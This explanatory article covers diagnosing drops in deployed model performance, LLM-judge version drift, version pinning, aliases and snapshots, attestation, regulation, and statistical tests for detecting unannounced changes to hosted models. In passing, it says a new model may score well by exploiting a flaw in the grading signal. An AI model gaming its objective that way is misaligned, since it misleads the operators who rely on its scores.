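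How the 15 points bear on the objective depends on what the company wanted in January. If it always wanted customers to know the next step but forgot to put that in the rules, the old standard was wrong from the start. If every bill showed the next step until a redesign in May removed it, the old standard became outdated only then. The scores are the same in both cases, so the company still needs dated evidence to tell which happened.

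The company also can't add 15 to 16 and announce a fall of 31 points, because the new standard may affect each cell differently. Suppose the full set of grades looks like this:

| | Old standard | New standard |
|---|---|---|
| Old model, January's questions | 90 | 75 |
| New model, January's questions | 88 | 80 |
| Old model, June's questions | 82 | 66 |
| New model, June's questions | 74 | 70 |

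The dashboard score fell 20 points, from 90 to 70, while the model, the questions and the grading standard all changed. By the new standard, the new model scores higher than the old one, by 5 points on January's questions and 4 on June's. The three changes can be applied in six possible orders, and averaging over them attributes 9.8 points of the fall to the questions, 10.3 to the standard, and a gain of 0.2 to the model. The new model makes more mistakes but explains the next step better, and these effects cancel in the average, so the shares alone would suggest that replacing the model had made no difference.

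Many companies now use a language model as the grader, or judge, and upgrading the judge can change their grading standard even if its wording stays the same. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) reports scores from twelve language models for 977 Brazilian student essays, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the essays 133 points lower on average than Sonnet 4.5 did. If a school switched from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 between two equally good year groups, its scores would show a large decline even though the students' writing was no worse. Calibrating each version against 100 essays with human scores reduced this false decline to 0.1 points on average. In a single deployment, the correction would typically be off by a few points, and it would be within 13 points 95% of the time.

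Correcting for the average difference between two model versions' scores isn't always enough. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had older and newer versions of three open-weight models score the same machine learning research proposals. The newer Qwen model was more lenient on average by about a third of a standard deviation, and a correction could remove most of that shift. The newer Gemma model was stricter than its predecessor on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, so no single correction would fit both. The newer Mistral model gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote a specific justification for each.

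Zhang and Yang recommend testing a new judge with about 200 calls before using it to grade anything important. If the judge can no longer distinguish good work from bad, the operator shouldn't use it. If it ranks cases in a different order, the operator should either rescore the old cases or keep the old judge. Recalibration is enough only when the scale has changed but the order hasn't. Zhang and Yang set the thresholds after seeing some of their data, but the rule also gave sensible diagnoses on two later pairs of commercial models.

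The grading procedure can affect grades more than the choice of model. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026), a study of exams conducted by a chatbot, describes an audit in which a different model regraded the students' transcripts. Only 35% of the 40 new grades matched the originals exactly. But the audit had also changed the procedure, because the original model built up its assessment turn by turn and the new one read the whole transcript afresh. When the researchers repeated the whole-transcript grading with the original model, they found that the procedure had caused the difference. They had tested three of the four combinations of model and procedure, which was enough to answer their question but not to measure any interaction between the two.

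### Attributing a decline to parts of the data

The crossed comparison treats the switch from January's questions to June's as one change, but the two sets may differ in several ways. The company can't collect the questions it would have received if only one of those differences had occurred. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early method for estimating what the scores would have been in such cases.

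The method starts from a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which. In a hospital, for example, a patient's age affects their vital signs, and both affect their chance of dying. The graph divides the data into separate mechanisms, such as how common each age is and which vital signs patients of a given age tend to have. These mechanisms replace the model and the questions from the billing example as the factors being compared. For every combination of mechanisms, the analyst estimates how the model would perform if only those had changed, then calculates Shapley shares from the estimates.

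No hospital has exactly the new mix of ages and the old vital signs at each age, so the analyst simulates one by giving each old case a weight:

weight = product, over the changed mechanisms, of (new probability ÷ old probability)

If 80-year-olds have become twice as common and nothing else has changed, each 80-year-old in the old data counts twice. The method therefore fails for any kind of patient who never appears in the old data. It also assumes that the graph is correct, that the data include all of its variables and that the mechanisms can change independently.

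Identifying the cause requires the graph as well as the numbers. Zhang and colleagues describe one case in which X influences Y and another in which Y influences X. The model's error rises by exactly the same amount in both, but the cause is a change in X in the first case and a change in Y in the second.

They also work through an example with input shift and concept shift together. The input X has mean μ and variance σ², the outcome is Y = θX plus noise, the model predicts φX, and the loss is the squared error. If μ moves from μ₁ to μ₂ and θ from θ₁ to θ₂, the shares of the change in average loss are

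inputs: ½(μ₂² − μ₁²) × [(θ₁ − φ)² + (θ₂ − φ)²]

concept: [σ² + ½(μ₁² + μ₂²)] × [(θ₂ − φ)² − (θ₁ − φ)²]

The share for the inputs contains θ₂ because a change in inputs matters more when the model has also become wrong about how they relate to the outcome. Take φ = 0.9 and σ² = 0.5, and let θ fall from 1 to 0.5 and μ from 1 to 0.5. The loss rises by 0.105. Concept shift added 0.169, and the input shift subtracted 0.064 by moving cases closer to zero, where an error in the slope adds less to the loss. A company that saw the inputs change and blamed them for the decline in performance would be mistaken, because the input shift made the decline smaller.

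The method mostly found the shifts that Zhang and colleagues had introduced in their tests. One network had learned to classify handwritten digits by their color, and when the link between color and digit changed, the method attributed the drop in accuracy to that change. In another test, they altered between one and six mechanisms behind synthetic pictures of faces, and the method identified the right ones 72% to 100% of the time, depending on how many had been altered. Some of the misses may not be errors, since altering a mechanism doesn't always affect the model's accuracy.

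The most practical test used a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. The researchers trained it on patients from the American Midwest and applied it in the South. They left many older patients out of the Midwestern data to create a known difference in age. The method assigned 29.5% of the increase in error to age. Adding older Midwestern patients to the training data reduced the decline in performance by 36.6%, and worked better than retraining on the few available Southern records or on data from both regions combined.

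The shares can be imprecise, however. In the example with X and Y, the true concept share was 0.169, and the typical error in estimating it was about 0.18 with 1,000 samples and about 0.04 with 50,000. The intensive care test used only 250 Southern records, so its figure of 29.5% is probably rough.

Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues (2025) extended the approach in *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* by including the grading standard as a mechanism. Their models outline multiple sclerosis lesions on brain scans, using data from 53 patients, four centers and seven annotators. When they trained on one annotator's outlines and tested on another's, differences in annotation accounted for an average of 7.4 points of the decline in performance, and differences in the images accounted for 1.6. When they tested on scans from a new center,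 the images accounted for an average of 6.5 points and annotation for 2.6. The results varied so much around these averages that a hospital couldn't assume the same split would apply to it.

*Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding the company's own software to the graph, including the model version and the freshness of the data. An engineer would first find which subsystem a shift came from, then look for a faulty part inside it, and consider changes in the outside world only after ruling out internal causes. One possible result is "cannot determine", which seems right, since an unrecorded product change can look just like a change in customers.

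These methods explain changes in performance against the recorded outcome, so they can't show whether that outcome was ever the right one. A formula in *Learning under random distributional shifts* (Bansak, Paulson and Rothenhäusler, 2023) comes closer. It covers predictions of a long-term outcome from a model trained on an early proxy, and it splits the squared error into three main parts:

error = original proxy gap + κ × unpredictable part of the gap + error from the latest shift

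Here κ measures how strongly the world shifted between the two earlier periods. The middle term grows with κ, but the original gap remains even if κ is zero, as it would under a wrong objective. Estimating these terms requires old cases with both outcomes on record. The formula assumes that shifts are random and don't tend to continue in the same direction, so it doesn't describe a signal that gets steadily worse.

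### Rollback as an experiment

When operators suspect a new model, they often put the old one back, which also tests the old model on current inputs. In the billing example, a rollback in June would raise the score from 74 to 82 by the old standard. This 8-point gain is the relevant effect for choosing which model to run in June, but the relevant effect is 2 points when judging whether the release looked like a mistake on January's evidence. The Shapley share of 5 points is not the right figure for either purpose.

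A rollback is a fair test only if the inputs stay the same when the old model replaces the new one. Suppose June's difficult questions came from an error on that month's bills, which the company corrected on the day of the rollback. If the questions went back to normal, the score would rise from 74 to 90, and the new model would seem to have caused the whole decline. But the new model would have scored 88 on the same questions, so the rollback would account for only 2 of the 16 points gained. The company could avoid this mistake by running both models at once on randomly chosen halves of the traffic.

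Even in a fair test, the old model scores 8 points lower on June's questions than on January's, and restoring it doesn't explain that part of the decline. A successful rollback also doesn't show that the objective was sound, because the new model may only have exploited a flaw in the signal more effectively than the old one did.

Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, define a similar quantity for repairs to a data pipeline, called "repair gain". It is the model's performance on today's population with one part restored, minus its performance with nothing restored. They tested it on a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music streaming service, after adding five faults to its data. In week 9, correcting a fault in the currency units brought by far the largest gain, although a test on the old population suggested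 that the correction would do slight harm. In week 12, restoring an outdated record of listening activity lowered the model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall. So an operator can correctly identify a change, reverse it and still make the results worse by the chosen measure.

### Monitoring without outcomes

Graders can judge a billing reply as soon as they read it, but they can't judge a prediction about the future until the outcome is known. In the streaming example, outcomes took 37 days to arrive. Until then, it is often impossible to calculate ordinary measures of performance, as Mougan Navarro (2025) notes in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*. Operators watch the inputs and predictions instead.

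Monitoring only inputs and predictions cannot reveal a pure concept shift. Suppose a model predicts that 1,000 customers of a certain kind will renew their subscriptions. In January, 900 of them do. In June, the same kinds of customers arrive in the same numbers and the model makes the same predictions, but only 600 renew because a competitor has cut its prices. Accuracy has fallen from 90% to 60%, but every statistic calculated from the inputs and predictions is the same in both months because the inputs and predictions are identical.

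Methods that estimate accuracy without outcomes have to make assumptions about what changed. Importance weighting, for example, assumes that the same inputs still lead to the same outcomes. Leest and colleagues tested it on two changes that can look alike in the data. In the first, users were listening less. In the second, a failed database join recorded zero activity for people who were still listening. The estimated F1 score was off by 0.01 in the first case and by 0.16 in the second. Assuming that nothing had changed gave an error of 0.09 in the second case.

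Their own method uses records from the pipeline to distinguish such cases, and it usually gave better estimates in tests where it was given the faults that were present. But it missed a sharp decline in week 8, when the share of subscribers leaving nearly doubled from the week before. The decline occurred even without the faults they had added, and they did not establish its cause.

A good explanation of a model's predictions doesn't solve this problem either. *ShapShift* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) attributes changes in a model's average prediction to changes in particular groups of cases, without a causal graph or outcomes. In one example, a model's predicted rate of malignant breast tumors fell by 25.3 percentage points between January 1989 and later dates. The method left only 0.4% of this change unexplained and traced most of it to one feature of the cells that had become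 more common. This helps explain why the predictions moved, but the explanation would be the same whether or not the later patients really had fewer malignant tumors.

### Where replay breaks down

The crossed comparison also assumes that the company can replay old inputs to a new model. This works well for single questions, but in a longer conversation each customer message depends on the assistant's previous reply. Suppose the old model asked for an invoice number and the customer typed it in. If the new model looks up the invoice itself, the customer's recorded reply no longer fits the conversation.

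The company can give the new model only the opening question, or the logged conversation up to some point, and grade its next reply. Neither method shows how a whole conversation with the new model would have gone. A simulated customer can continue the conversation, but the result depends on how closely the simulation matches real customers.

Replay also can't show how people would have reacted to the new model's outputs. Graders can decide whether a new reply to a January question is correct, but they can't observe whether the customer would have paid the bill, called back or stopped being a customer. The problem is worse when the recorded outcome is a reaction, such as a click, because nobody could have clicked on a video that the old system never showed.

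A model can also change the inputs it later receives, which complicates the comparison. Leest and colleagues (2025) give the example of a company that uses one model to choose which customers to contact and another to choose the offer, so a new contact policy changes which customers the second model sees. In the billing example, vague replies from the new model might lead customers to write back with longer and angrier questions. Those questions would be in June's sample, so the crossed comparison would count their difficulty among the 11 points attributed to inputs, even though the new model had caused it.

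A rollback might then recover 8 points at first and more over the following weeks, as the angry follow-ups stopped. But the questions might also have become easier for some other reason. To tell the difference, the company would need to have kept a randomly chosen group of customers on the old model all along, so it could compare their questions with everyone else's.

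## What version pinning holds fixed

A company can use an old model for comparison only if the model stays the same. Pinning a system means that the same version keeps answering requests until the operator chooses to install an update. The pinned system then acts as the control in an experiment. If its results get worse by more than chance would explain, the cause must be the cases it receives, the people who use it or the standard its graders apply.

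In the billing example, the old model scored 90 on January's questions and 82 on June's. If the company had pinned everything that produces a reply, no update could explain that 8-point fall. Pinning rules out two of the five explanations for a change in behavior, a change the operator made and stronger optimization that exposes a flaw in the objective, because both require a change to the responding system. If the proxy gap of a pinned system grows, the mix of cases, the meaning of the signal or people's wishes must have changed. Pinning can't show whether the gap existed at the start, so the company still needs an audit from launch.

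A pinned language model also doesn't give identical replies every time, because the software usually picks words partly at random. Suppose the company runs the pinned assistant twice on the same 400 questions, and 6% of the questions pass in one run and fail in the other. The standard error of the difference between the two scores is √(0.06 / 400), or about 1.2 percentage points. If a replay of January's questions scores 84% instead of 90%, something the company thought it had pinned has probably changed.

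### Aliases, snapshots and the layers under a name

A company that rents a language model can't keep the model's weights fixed itself. It names a model in each request to the provider's API (the interface through which one program calls another), and the provider determines which version that name refers to. A snapshot is a name meant to stay with one version, while an alias is a name the provider may point at a newer one. In a 2023 post quoted in the forum thread *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*, OpenAI explained that it lets customers pin a version because a new one can do better on most measures and still do worse on some tasks.

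The model behind an alias can change often. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists updates to `chat-latest`, which follows the model used in ChatGPT, on August 6, October 7 and November 24, 2026. Google pointed `gemini-flash-latest` at Gemini 3 Flash Preview in January 2026 and at Gemini 3.5 Flash in May. A billing assistant built on Google's alias would have changed models between January and June without an edit to the company's code.

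A model's name doesn't reliably show whether it is an alias or a snapshot. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that `claude-sonnet-4-5` was an alias for the latest dated version of that model, but `claude-sonnet-4-6` is a snapshot, because Anthropic stopped putting dates in its names with the 4.6 generation. OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* describes snapshots as a way to lock in a version, but in September 2026 it listed only `gpt-6-astra`, with no dated version.

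Even a true snapshot may fix only the weights. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, list other layers that can change under the same name:

- system prompts, including hidden instructions that the provider adds
- retrieval and tools, such as a search index whose contents change daily
- filters and safety classifiers, which can block a reply the model would still have given
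- inference settings, such as temperature, which controls how often the software picks a less likely word
- the routing of requests
- serving software and hardware, which can round numbers differently and so tip a close choice between two words

Anthropic likewise says that the weights behind a model ID stay fixed, but that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change, which occasionally produces minor differences in behavior. If a model's behavior changes under the same ID, Anthropic considers an infrastructure update the most likely cause. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, have found that the differences aren't always minor.

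A deployed system can change while its model name stays the same. According to OpenAI's changelog, the company released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on September 22, 2026, and three days later fixed an image-encoding bug that had degraded their understanding of images. It kept the names and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. Although OpenAI announced the fix, a customer who recorded only the model name would have treated tests from September 24 and September 26 as tests of the same system.

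Customers can also hold fewer settings fixed than before. Researchers often set the temperature to zero to reduce randomness. GPT-6 Astra doesn't accept a custom temperature, and Google deprecated the setting in July 2026. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the version of its API dated October 21, 2026 rejects the setting for every model. A 2025 test script that fixed the temperature may no longer run, and if the customer deletes that line, the provider chooses the temperature.

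### Pinning an in-house system

A company that runs its own model controls every layer, but it also has more to pin. A fraud detector or recommender is usually a chain of programs, and the trained model is only one of them.

Suppose a fraud detector's features (the inputs computed for each case) include the number of payments a card has made in the past 24 hours, and an engineer rewrites this feature to count payments since midnight. At half past midnight, a stolen card that has made nine payments since 11 p.m. might show nine under the old rule and two under the new one. The detector may then miss the fraud, even though its weights haven't changed. So the company has to pin the code that computes each feature and any tables that code reads.

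Decision thresholds need the same care. Suppose the detector blocks payments that score above 0.9, and somebody lowers the threshold to 0.8. Each payment gets the same score as before, but the detector blocks more payments. Customers may then complain about refused cards even though neither the model nor the pattern of fraud has changed.

Recommenders often combine several predictions into one ranking score. Suppose a video's score is the chance of a click plus three times the chance that the viewer finishes it, and the operator later cuts the weight on finishing from three to one.

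| | Chance of click | Chance of finishing | Score with weight 3 | Score with weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video A | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Video B | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.51 | 0.27 |

Video B ranks first before the change and video A after it, although the model's predictions are the same. An engineer who didn't know about the edit could easily mistake the result for a change in viewers' tastes. The same applies to reward weights used in training, except that their effect appears only after the next training run. A dated record of these weights also helps show what the operator was trying to achieve at the time.

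Systems that retrain every night are harder to pin because the same training program produces different weights when it runs on new data. The company has to keep either the trained weights or the exact data, code and random seed that produced them. It can identify each file by a hash, a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if they do. Git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code, also identifies each saved version by a hash, as Ristea and Mavroudis note, while a Git branch is a name that moves on to newer versions. A company that records its detector's version as "the main branch" has therefore recorded an alias that may later refer to a different version.

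### Referential stability

Providers of hosted models don't usually publish a hash of everything behind a name, so outsiders can't check whether January's system is still running. Ristea and Mavroudis call the missing property referential stability. They define a resolution, r, as a mapping from an identifier, i, such as a model name, to a system configuration, or to ⊥ if the name leads nowhere. The resolution is stable for that identifier over a context C if every observation in C reaches the same configuration, s:

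r(i; c) = s, for every c in C

A name is unstable in a given context when it leads to more than one "materially different" configuration there. The context can be a period, a country, a group of users or some combination, so a name could be stable for American customers during May but unstable for all customers over the year.

Testers examine a particular configuration, but readers apply the result to any system with the same name. Ristea and Mavroudis call a claim "bound" if the name identifies a configuration and keeps identifying the same one throughout the context in which people will rely on the claim. Suppose an auditor finds in January that a hosted model refuses 98% of dangerous requests, and the provider replaces a filter in March. By June the claim is unbound. It is still true of January's system and may be true of June's, but nobody can tell from the name. If a second team now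 measures 91%, the first result may have been wrong, the second team may have tested differently, or the system may have changed.

Ristea and Mavroudis tested whether a provider's own metadata could settle such questions. OpenAI attaches a field called `system_fingerprint` to some API responses to identify the configuration that produced them. Between March 11 and May 10, 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis sent the same prompt to six model names from one American account, with the temperature at zero and a fixed seed. They sent it to each name in batches of 100 requests, collecting 11,600 observations per name and 69,600 in all.

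| Model name | Distinct fingerprints | Share of the commonest |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 snapshot | 37 | 18.8% |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 snapshot | 77 | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 snapshot | 129 | 10.2% |
| GPT-4o, undated alias | 137 | 10.4% |
| GPT-4.1, April 2025 snapshot | 163 | 8.4% |
| GPT-4.1, undated alias | 223 | 7.2% |

If each dated name had led to one configuration with one fingerprint, its row would show 1 and 100%, but even the steadiest snapshot had 37 values. The field still carries some information about which model is running. The alias `gpt-4o` shared 121 of its 137 values with the August 2024 snapshot, which OpenAI listed as its target. The May and November 2024 snapshots shared no values with any other name.

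A new fingerprint indicates a changed configuration, but it doesn't prove changed behavior. A provider might assign a new value to each combination of hardware and software, and two combinations could give equally good replies. Ristea and Mavroudis analyzed the fingerprints, not the replies, and OpenAI hasn't published exactly what the field covers. So the study doesn't show that the snapshots were unstable by its own definition, which requires a material difference.

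An auditor can't use the field to decide whether today's system is the one tested last month. Treating every new value as a new model would have raised at least 36 alarms in two months, even for the steadiest snapshot. An unchanged value wouldn't prove much either, since a provider could change a filter that the field doesn't cover. OpenAI now marks the field as deprecated and has left it out of its newer Responses API. Outsiders have to test the outputs statistically to learn whether behavior has changed.

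### Notice and retirement

Pins on hosted models eventually run out. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and three months for specialized variants, while previews may get only about two weeks. It allows itself a faster timetable for safety or compliance reasons. On October 14, 2026 it gave notice that GPT-4.1 and two GPT-4o snapshots would shut down on January 14, 2027. That is three months, half the stated minimum for generally available models, and the notice doesn't mention safety or compliance. All three snapshots were in the fingerprint study, so most outsiders will soon be unable to repeat it. (OpenAI may sell some developers dedicated capacity after a shutdown.)

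People who use a chatbot app may get less warning. OpenAI (2026) announced on January 29 that it would remove GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT on February 13, while leaving the API unchanged for now.

Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, got 60 days, from November 23, 2026 to January 22, 2027. After retirement, requests for the model fail with an error.

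Google sometimes redirects requests instead. On October 8, 2026, it deprecated Gemini 3.7 Flash, released eight weeks earlier, and announced that requests for it now went to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash went to 3.6 Flash. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, Google announced similar routing on December 1 for Gemini 4 Argon, which it had made generally available in October. The terms differ on Google Cloud, Google's platform for businesses, where Google announces a stable model's retirement date once the next stable version is out, blocks new access one month before that date, and makes the model inaccessible afterwards.

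Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud and retires them on a separate timetable. It warns that some models have a retirement date but no deprecation period before it. The tracking site *OpenAI API Changes & Updates* listed a March 31, 2026 retirement date for standard GPT-4o deployments, with automatic upgrades starting on March 9. A customer who had planned around the retirement date could have received a different model three weeks early.

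An error is better for diagnosis than a redirect. When Anthropic retires a model, its name goes from a configuration to ⊥ and the service stops, which nobody will mistake for drift. When Google redirects a name to another configuration, the service keeps working, and the company's dashboard may show a change in quality on October 8 even though every request in its logs still names Gemini 3.7 Flash. The pin then no longer works as a control, though somebody who checks Google's release notes can find the cause.

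### The cost of holding a system still

A pinned model can't adapt to drift. A search engine pinned in 2019 would have kept offering travel guides to people who searched for "Wuhan" during the outbreak. The problem is worse in fraud detection, because criminals can keep trying different payments until they find a kind that the unchanging detector approves.

Pinning also preserves faults. If customers could have pinned every layer of GPT-6 Sol on September 22, they would have kept the image-encoding bug. If someone finds wording that gets past a safety filter, a pinned filter will keep letting it through. Providers therefore have good reason to keep updating filters under a fixed model name, even though this makes comparisons harder.

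A company can avoid much of this drawback by serving the updated system to its customers and keeping a pinned version as a control. The control could answer a small random share of live requests, or only a set of archived questions. If the pinned version has a known security hole, using only archived questions is safer because customers can't reach it.

When a hosted control is about to retire, the company can run it alongside its replacement during the notice period and measure the difference. OpenAI's *API Overview* recommends combining pinned versions with evals (tests of the customer's own application) because behavior can change from one snapshot to the next. Suppose both models answer the same 400 questions, and on 8% of them one passes and the other fails. The standard error of the difference is about 1.4 points. After four such handovers, each with fresh questions, the errors combine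 to √4 × 1.4, or about 2.8 points. Comparisons over several years therefore become less precise, and they also depend on which questions the company used, as in the billing example.

Anthropic lists the loss of models for comparative research as one downside of retiring them. It has committed to preserving model weights for the long term and hopes to make past models publicly available again. That would help, but researchers would also need the old filters, prompts and serving software to rebuild the system people used.

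### Cryptographic attestation

Attestation would let an outsider verify the configuration without seeing the weights. In the scheme that Ristea and Mavroudis describe, it works as follows:

1. The provider runs the model in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the hardware whose contents the machine's owner can't alter without detection.
2. At startup, the provider commits to a particular set of weights and a serving configuration.
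3. The hardware produces a report that ties this software and hardware to a signing key, and the system signs each response with the key.
4. An auditor checks the signature and compares the report with the one from the system that the auditor tested.

Any change to what the report covers also changes the report. A related approach uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let a provider prove a fact, such as that it used the model with a certain hash, without revealing the model. This secrecy would suit at least some researchers. In the forum post *Feature Request*, users who wanted a dated snapshot of GPT-5's chat model said they didn't need to see its hidden system prompt, as long as the model's behavior stayed fixed.

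Attestation requires suitable hardware, a good deal of engineering and a key-management system that AI services don't yet have. Auditors have to trust the provider to set up the environment correctly, and the method gives no protection if the provider controls the whole attestation infrastructure. Outsiders can't use it unless the provider takes part.

A matching report is also informative only about the components it covers. If the provider attests the servers that run the weights but leaves out a safety filter, it can replace the filter without changing the report. With wider coverage, even a harmless software patch produces a new report, and the auditor has to judge whether the old findings still apply. If GPT-4.1 runs on hundreds of configurations at once, as its fingerprints suggest, an auditor might have to approve hundreds of reports.

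### Modified models in law

Regulators also have to decide which changes make an earlier assessment out of date. For high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, the EU's AI Act (2024) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original conformity assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system goes on learning after release, changes don't count if the provider determined them in advance and included them in the technical documentation. A lender that properly documented its nightly retraining might therefore let its credit model change every day under a single assessment.

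California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53, 2025) requires developers to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Large developers must also publish a justification for material changes to their safety framework, the document that explains how they manage catastrophic risks. Ristea and Mavroudis instead describe the law as requiring a justification for substantial modifications to a model.

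Under both laws, the provider is usually the first to judge whether a change is substantial. A new router or filter could change how a model answers billing questions without meeting either test. Ristea and Mavroudis argue that the AI Act relies on an audit remaining informative until somebody declares a change. If the provider declares nothing, a regulator can't tell from the model's name whether the audited system is still running. Ristea and Mavroudis recommend attestation for high-stakes regulatory decisions because a provider may have an incentive to hide a change.

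## Detecting unannounced model changes from outside

A company that rents a language model can't inspect its weights or serving software, but it can send the same prompts in January and June and compare the replies. If the replies differ by more than their usual variation, something in the serving configuration has probably changed. This test requires only an endpoint, the address at which one provider offers one model.

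*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats detecting a model change as a two-sample test, the standard way to check whether two sets of observations come from the same distribution. To compare January with June, for example, an auditor samples the endpoint's replies to the same prompts in each month and tests the hypothesis that the distribution of replies is the same. The auditor doesn't have to judge which replies are good, so the test works even for tasks without an answer key. But the auditor needs replies collected in January, unless the model's weights are public and the auditor can still run the original.

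### Why identical requests get different replies

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives each possible next token i a score zᵢ, and the software picks that token with probability proportional to e^(zᵢ/T), where T is the temperature. Unless T is very low, two identical requests will often get different replies.

At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the token with the highest score, but replies to the same prompt can still vary. For Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the open-weight model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and 8 gave it as New York City.

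The variation comes from rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition matters: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Servers process requests in batches, and batch size affects the order in which the chips add numbers. The same request can therefore produce slightly different token scores at busy and quiet times. If the top two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one the software picks, and the rest of the reply depends on that choice.

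He also wrote code that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With this code, all 1,000 replies were identical, but the model ran more slowly. A smaller model took 42 seconds to write 1,000 short replies, instead of the usual 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode, built on this work, for the widely used serving program SGLang. Where providers don't use such a mode, replies vary with the load on their servers and with the chip that handles the request.

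One different reply in June is weak evidence of an update. The auditor needs many replies from each month, preferably collected at similar times of day, because a busier server can also shift the results.

### Model Equality Testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin measure the difference between two samples with the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. Their preferred version takes pairs of replies to the same prompt and counts the positions at which both have the same token. Leaving out a scaling factor,

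MMD = average matches within January + average matches within June − 2 × average matches between the months

Suppose two replies from the same month, January or June, match at 12 positions on average, but a January reply and a June reply match at only 9. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. It would be close to zero if nothing had changed. To get a p-value, the auditor can shuffle the replies between the two months many times and calculate the fraction of shuffles that give an MMD at least as large.

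In simulations with ten replies to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median power (the chance of detecting a real change) of 77.4% against compressed or watermarked copies of a model, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. It was much weaker when the only difference was a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. The test could also detect changes in behavior unrelated to a model's extra training. After a model was trained a little more on computer code, the test detected a difference in how it continued Wikipedia articles more than half the time.

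Gao, Liang and Guestrin then tested 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. They compared each endpoint with the weights Meta had published, and 11 of the 31 differed significantly. One of Perplexity's endpoints was about as far from the published Llama model as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Each audit cost less than $1. Because the audits didn't include earlier samples from the same endpoints, the results don't show whether the 11 had changed or had been different since launch.

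### Log-probability tracking

Even at less than a dollar each, such audits become expensive if an auditor wants to check hundreds of endpoints every hour. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, reduce the prompt to the letter "x" and the reply to a single token. Some APIs also report the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely candidates for that token. A token with a 50% chance, for example, has a log probability of about −0.69. These numbers contain more information than the reply because they show how likely each candidate was.

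Rounding makes the log probabilities vary from one request to the next, so the method compares averages:

1. Send "x" the same number of times in each period and record the log probabilities.
2. If a token is missing from one response's list, give it the lowest value on that list, since its true value can't be higher.
3. Average each token's values within each period.
4. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, and average these differences over all the tokens. The result is the test statistic, S.
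5. Shuffle the responses between the periods many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give an S at least as large as the real one.

Suppose three tokens average −0.50, −1.20 and −3.00 in January, and −0.52, −1.30 and −2.88 in June. Then S = (0.02 + 0.10 + 0.12) / 3 = 0.08. If 4 of 1,000 shuffles give 0.08 or more, the p-value is 0.004.

To find out how small a change the method can detect, Chauvin and colleagues built TinyChange, a benchmark that makes 58 altered copies of a model. Some copies get 1 to 512 extra training steps, with one conversation per step. Others lose a fraction of their weights or gain random noise. The researchers applied the benchmark to five open-weight models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, for a total of 290 copies.

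The team compared its method with Model Equality Testing and with a benchmark test that looks for changes in accuracy on 100 algebra questions. The table gives each method's area under the ROC curve (AUC, where 0.5 is chance) and the cost of sending its prompts once an hour for a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

| Method | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
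| Algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The difference in cost is more certain than the difference in accuracy, since the 95% intervals for log-probability tracking (0.864 to 0.958) and the algebra questions (0.802 to 0.944) overlap. Log-probability tracking had its clearest advantage on very small changes. It reliably detected the removal of one weight in 1,024, while the algebra questions needed the removal of one in 16 and Model Equality Testing needed half. Changes made with LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that uses fewer resources and alters the model much less, were hard to detect with all three methods. In one model, a single LoRA step moved the weights about 3,000 times less than an ordinary training step.

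### Monitoring 189 endpoints

Chauvin and colleagues also sent "x" every hour for more than four months to 189 real endpoints from ten providers. For each endpoint, they compared each batch of 24 responses with the previous 24. To avoid false alarms, they counted a change only if S exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year.

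This rule is much stricter than the laboratory tests. An S of 1.0 means a typical token's probability rose or fell by a factor of about 2.7, so the count probably leaves out many smaller changes.

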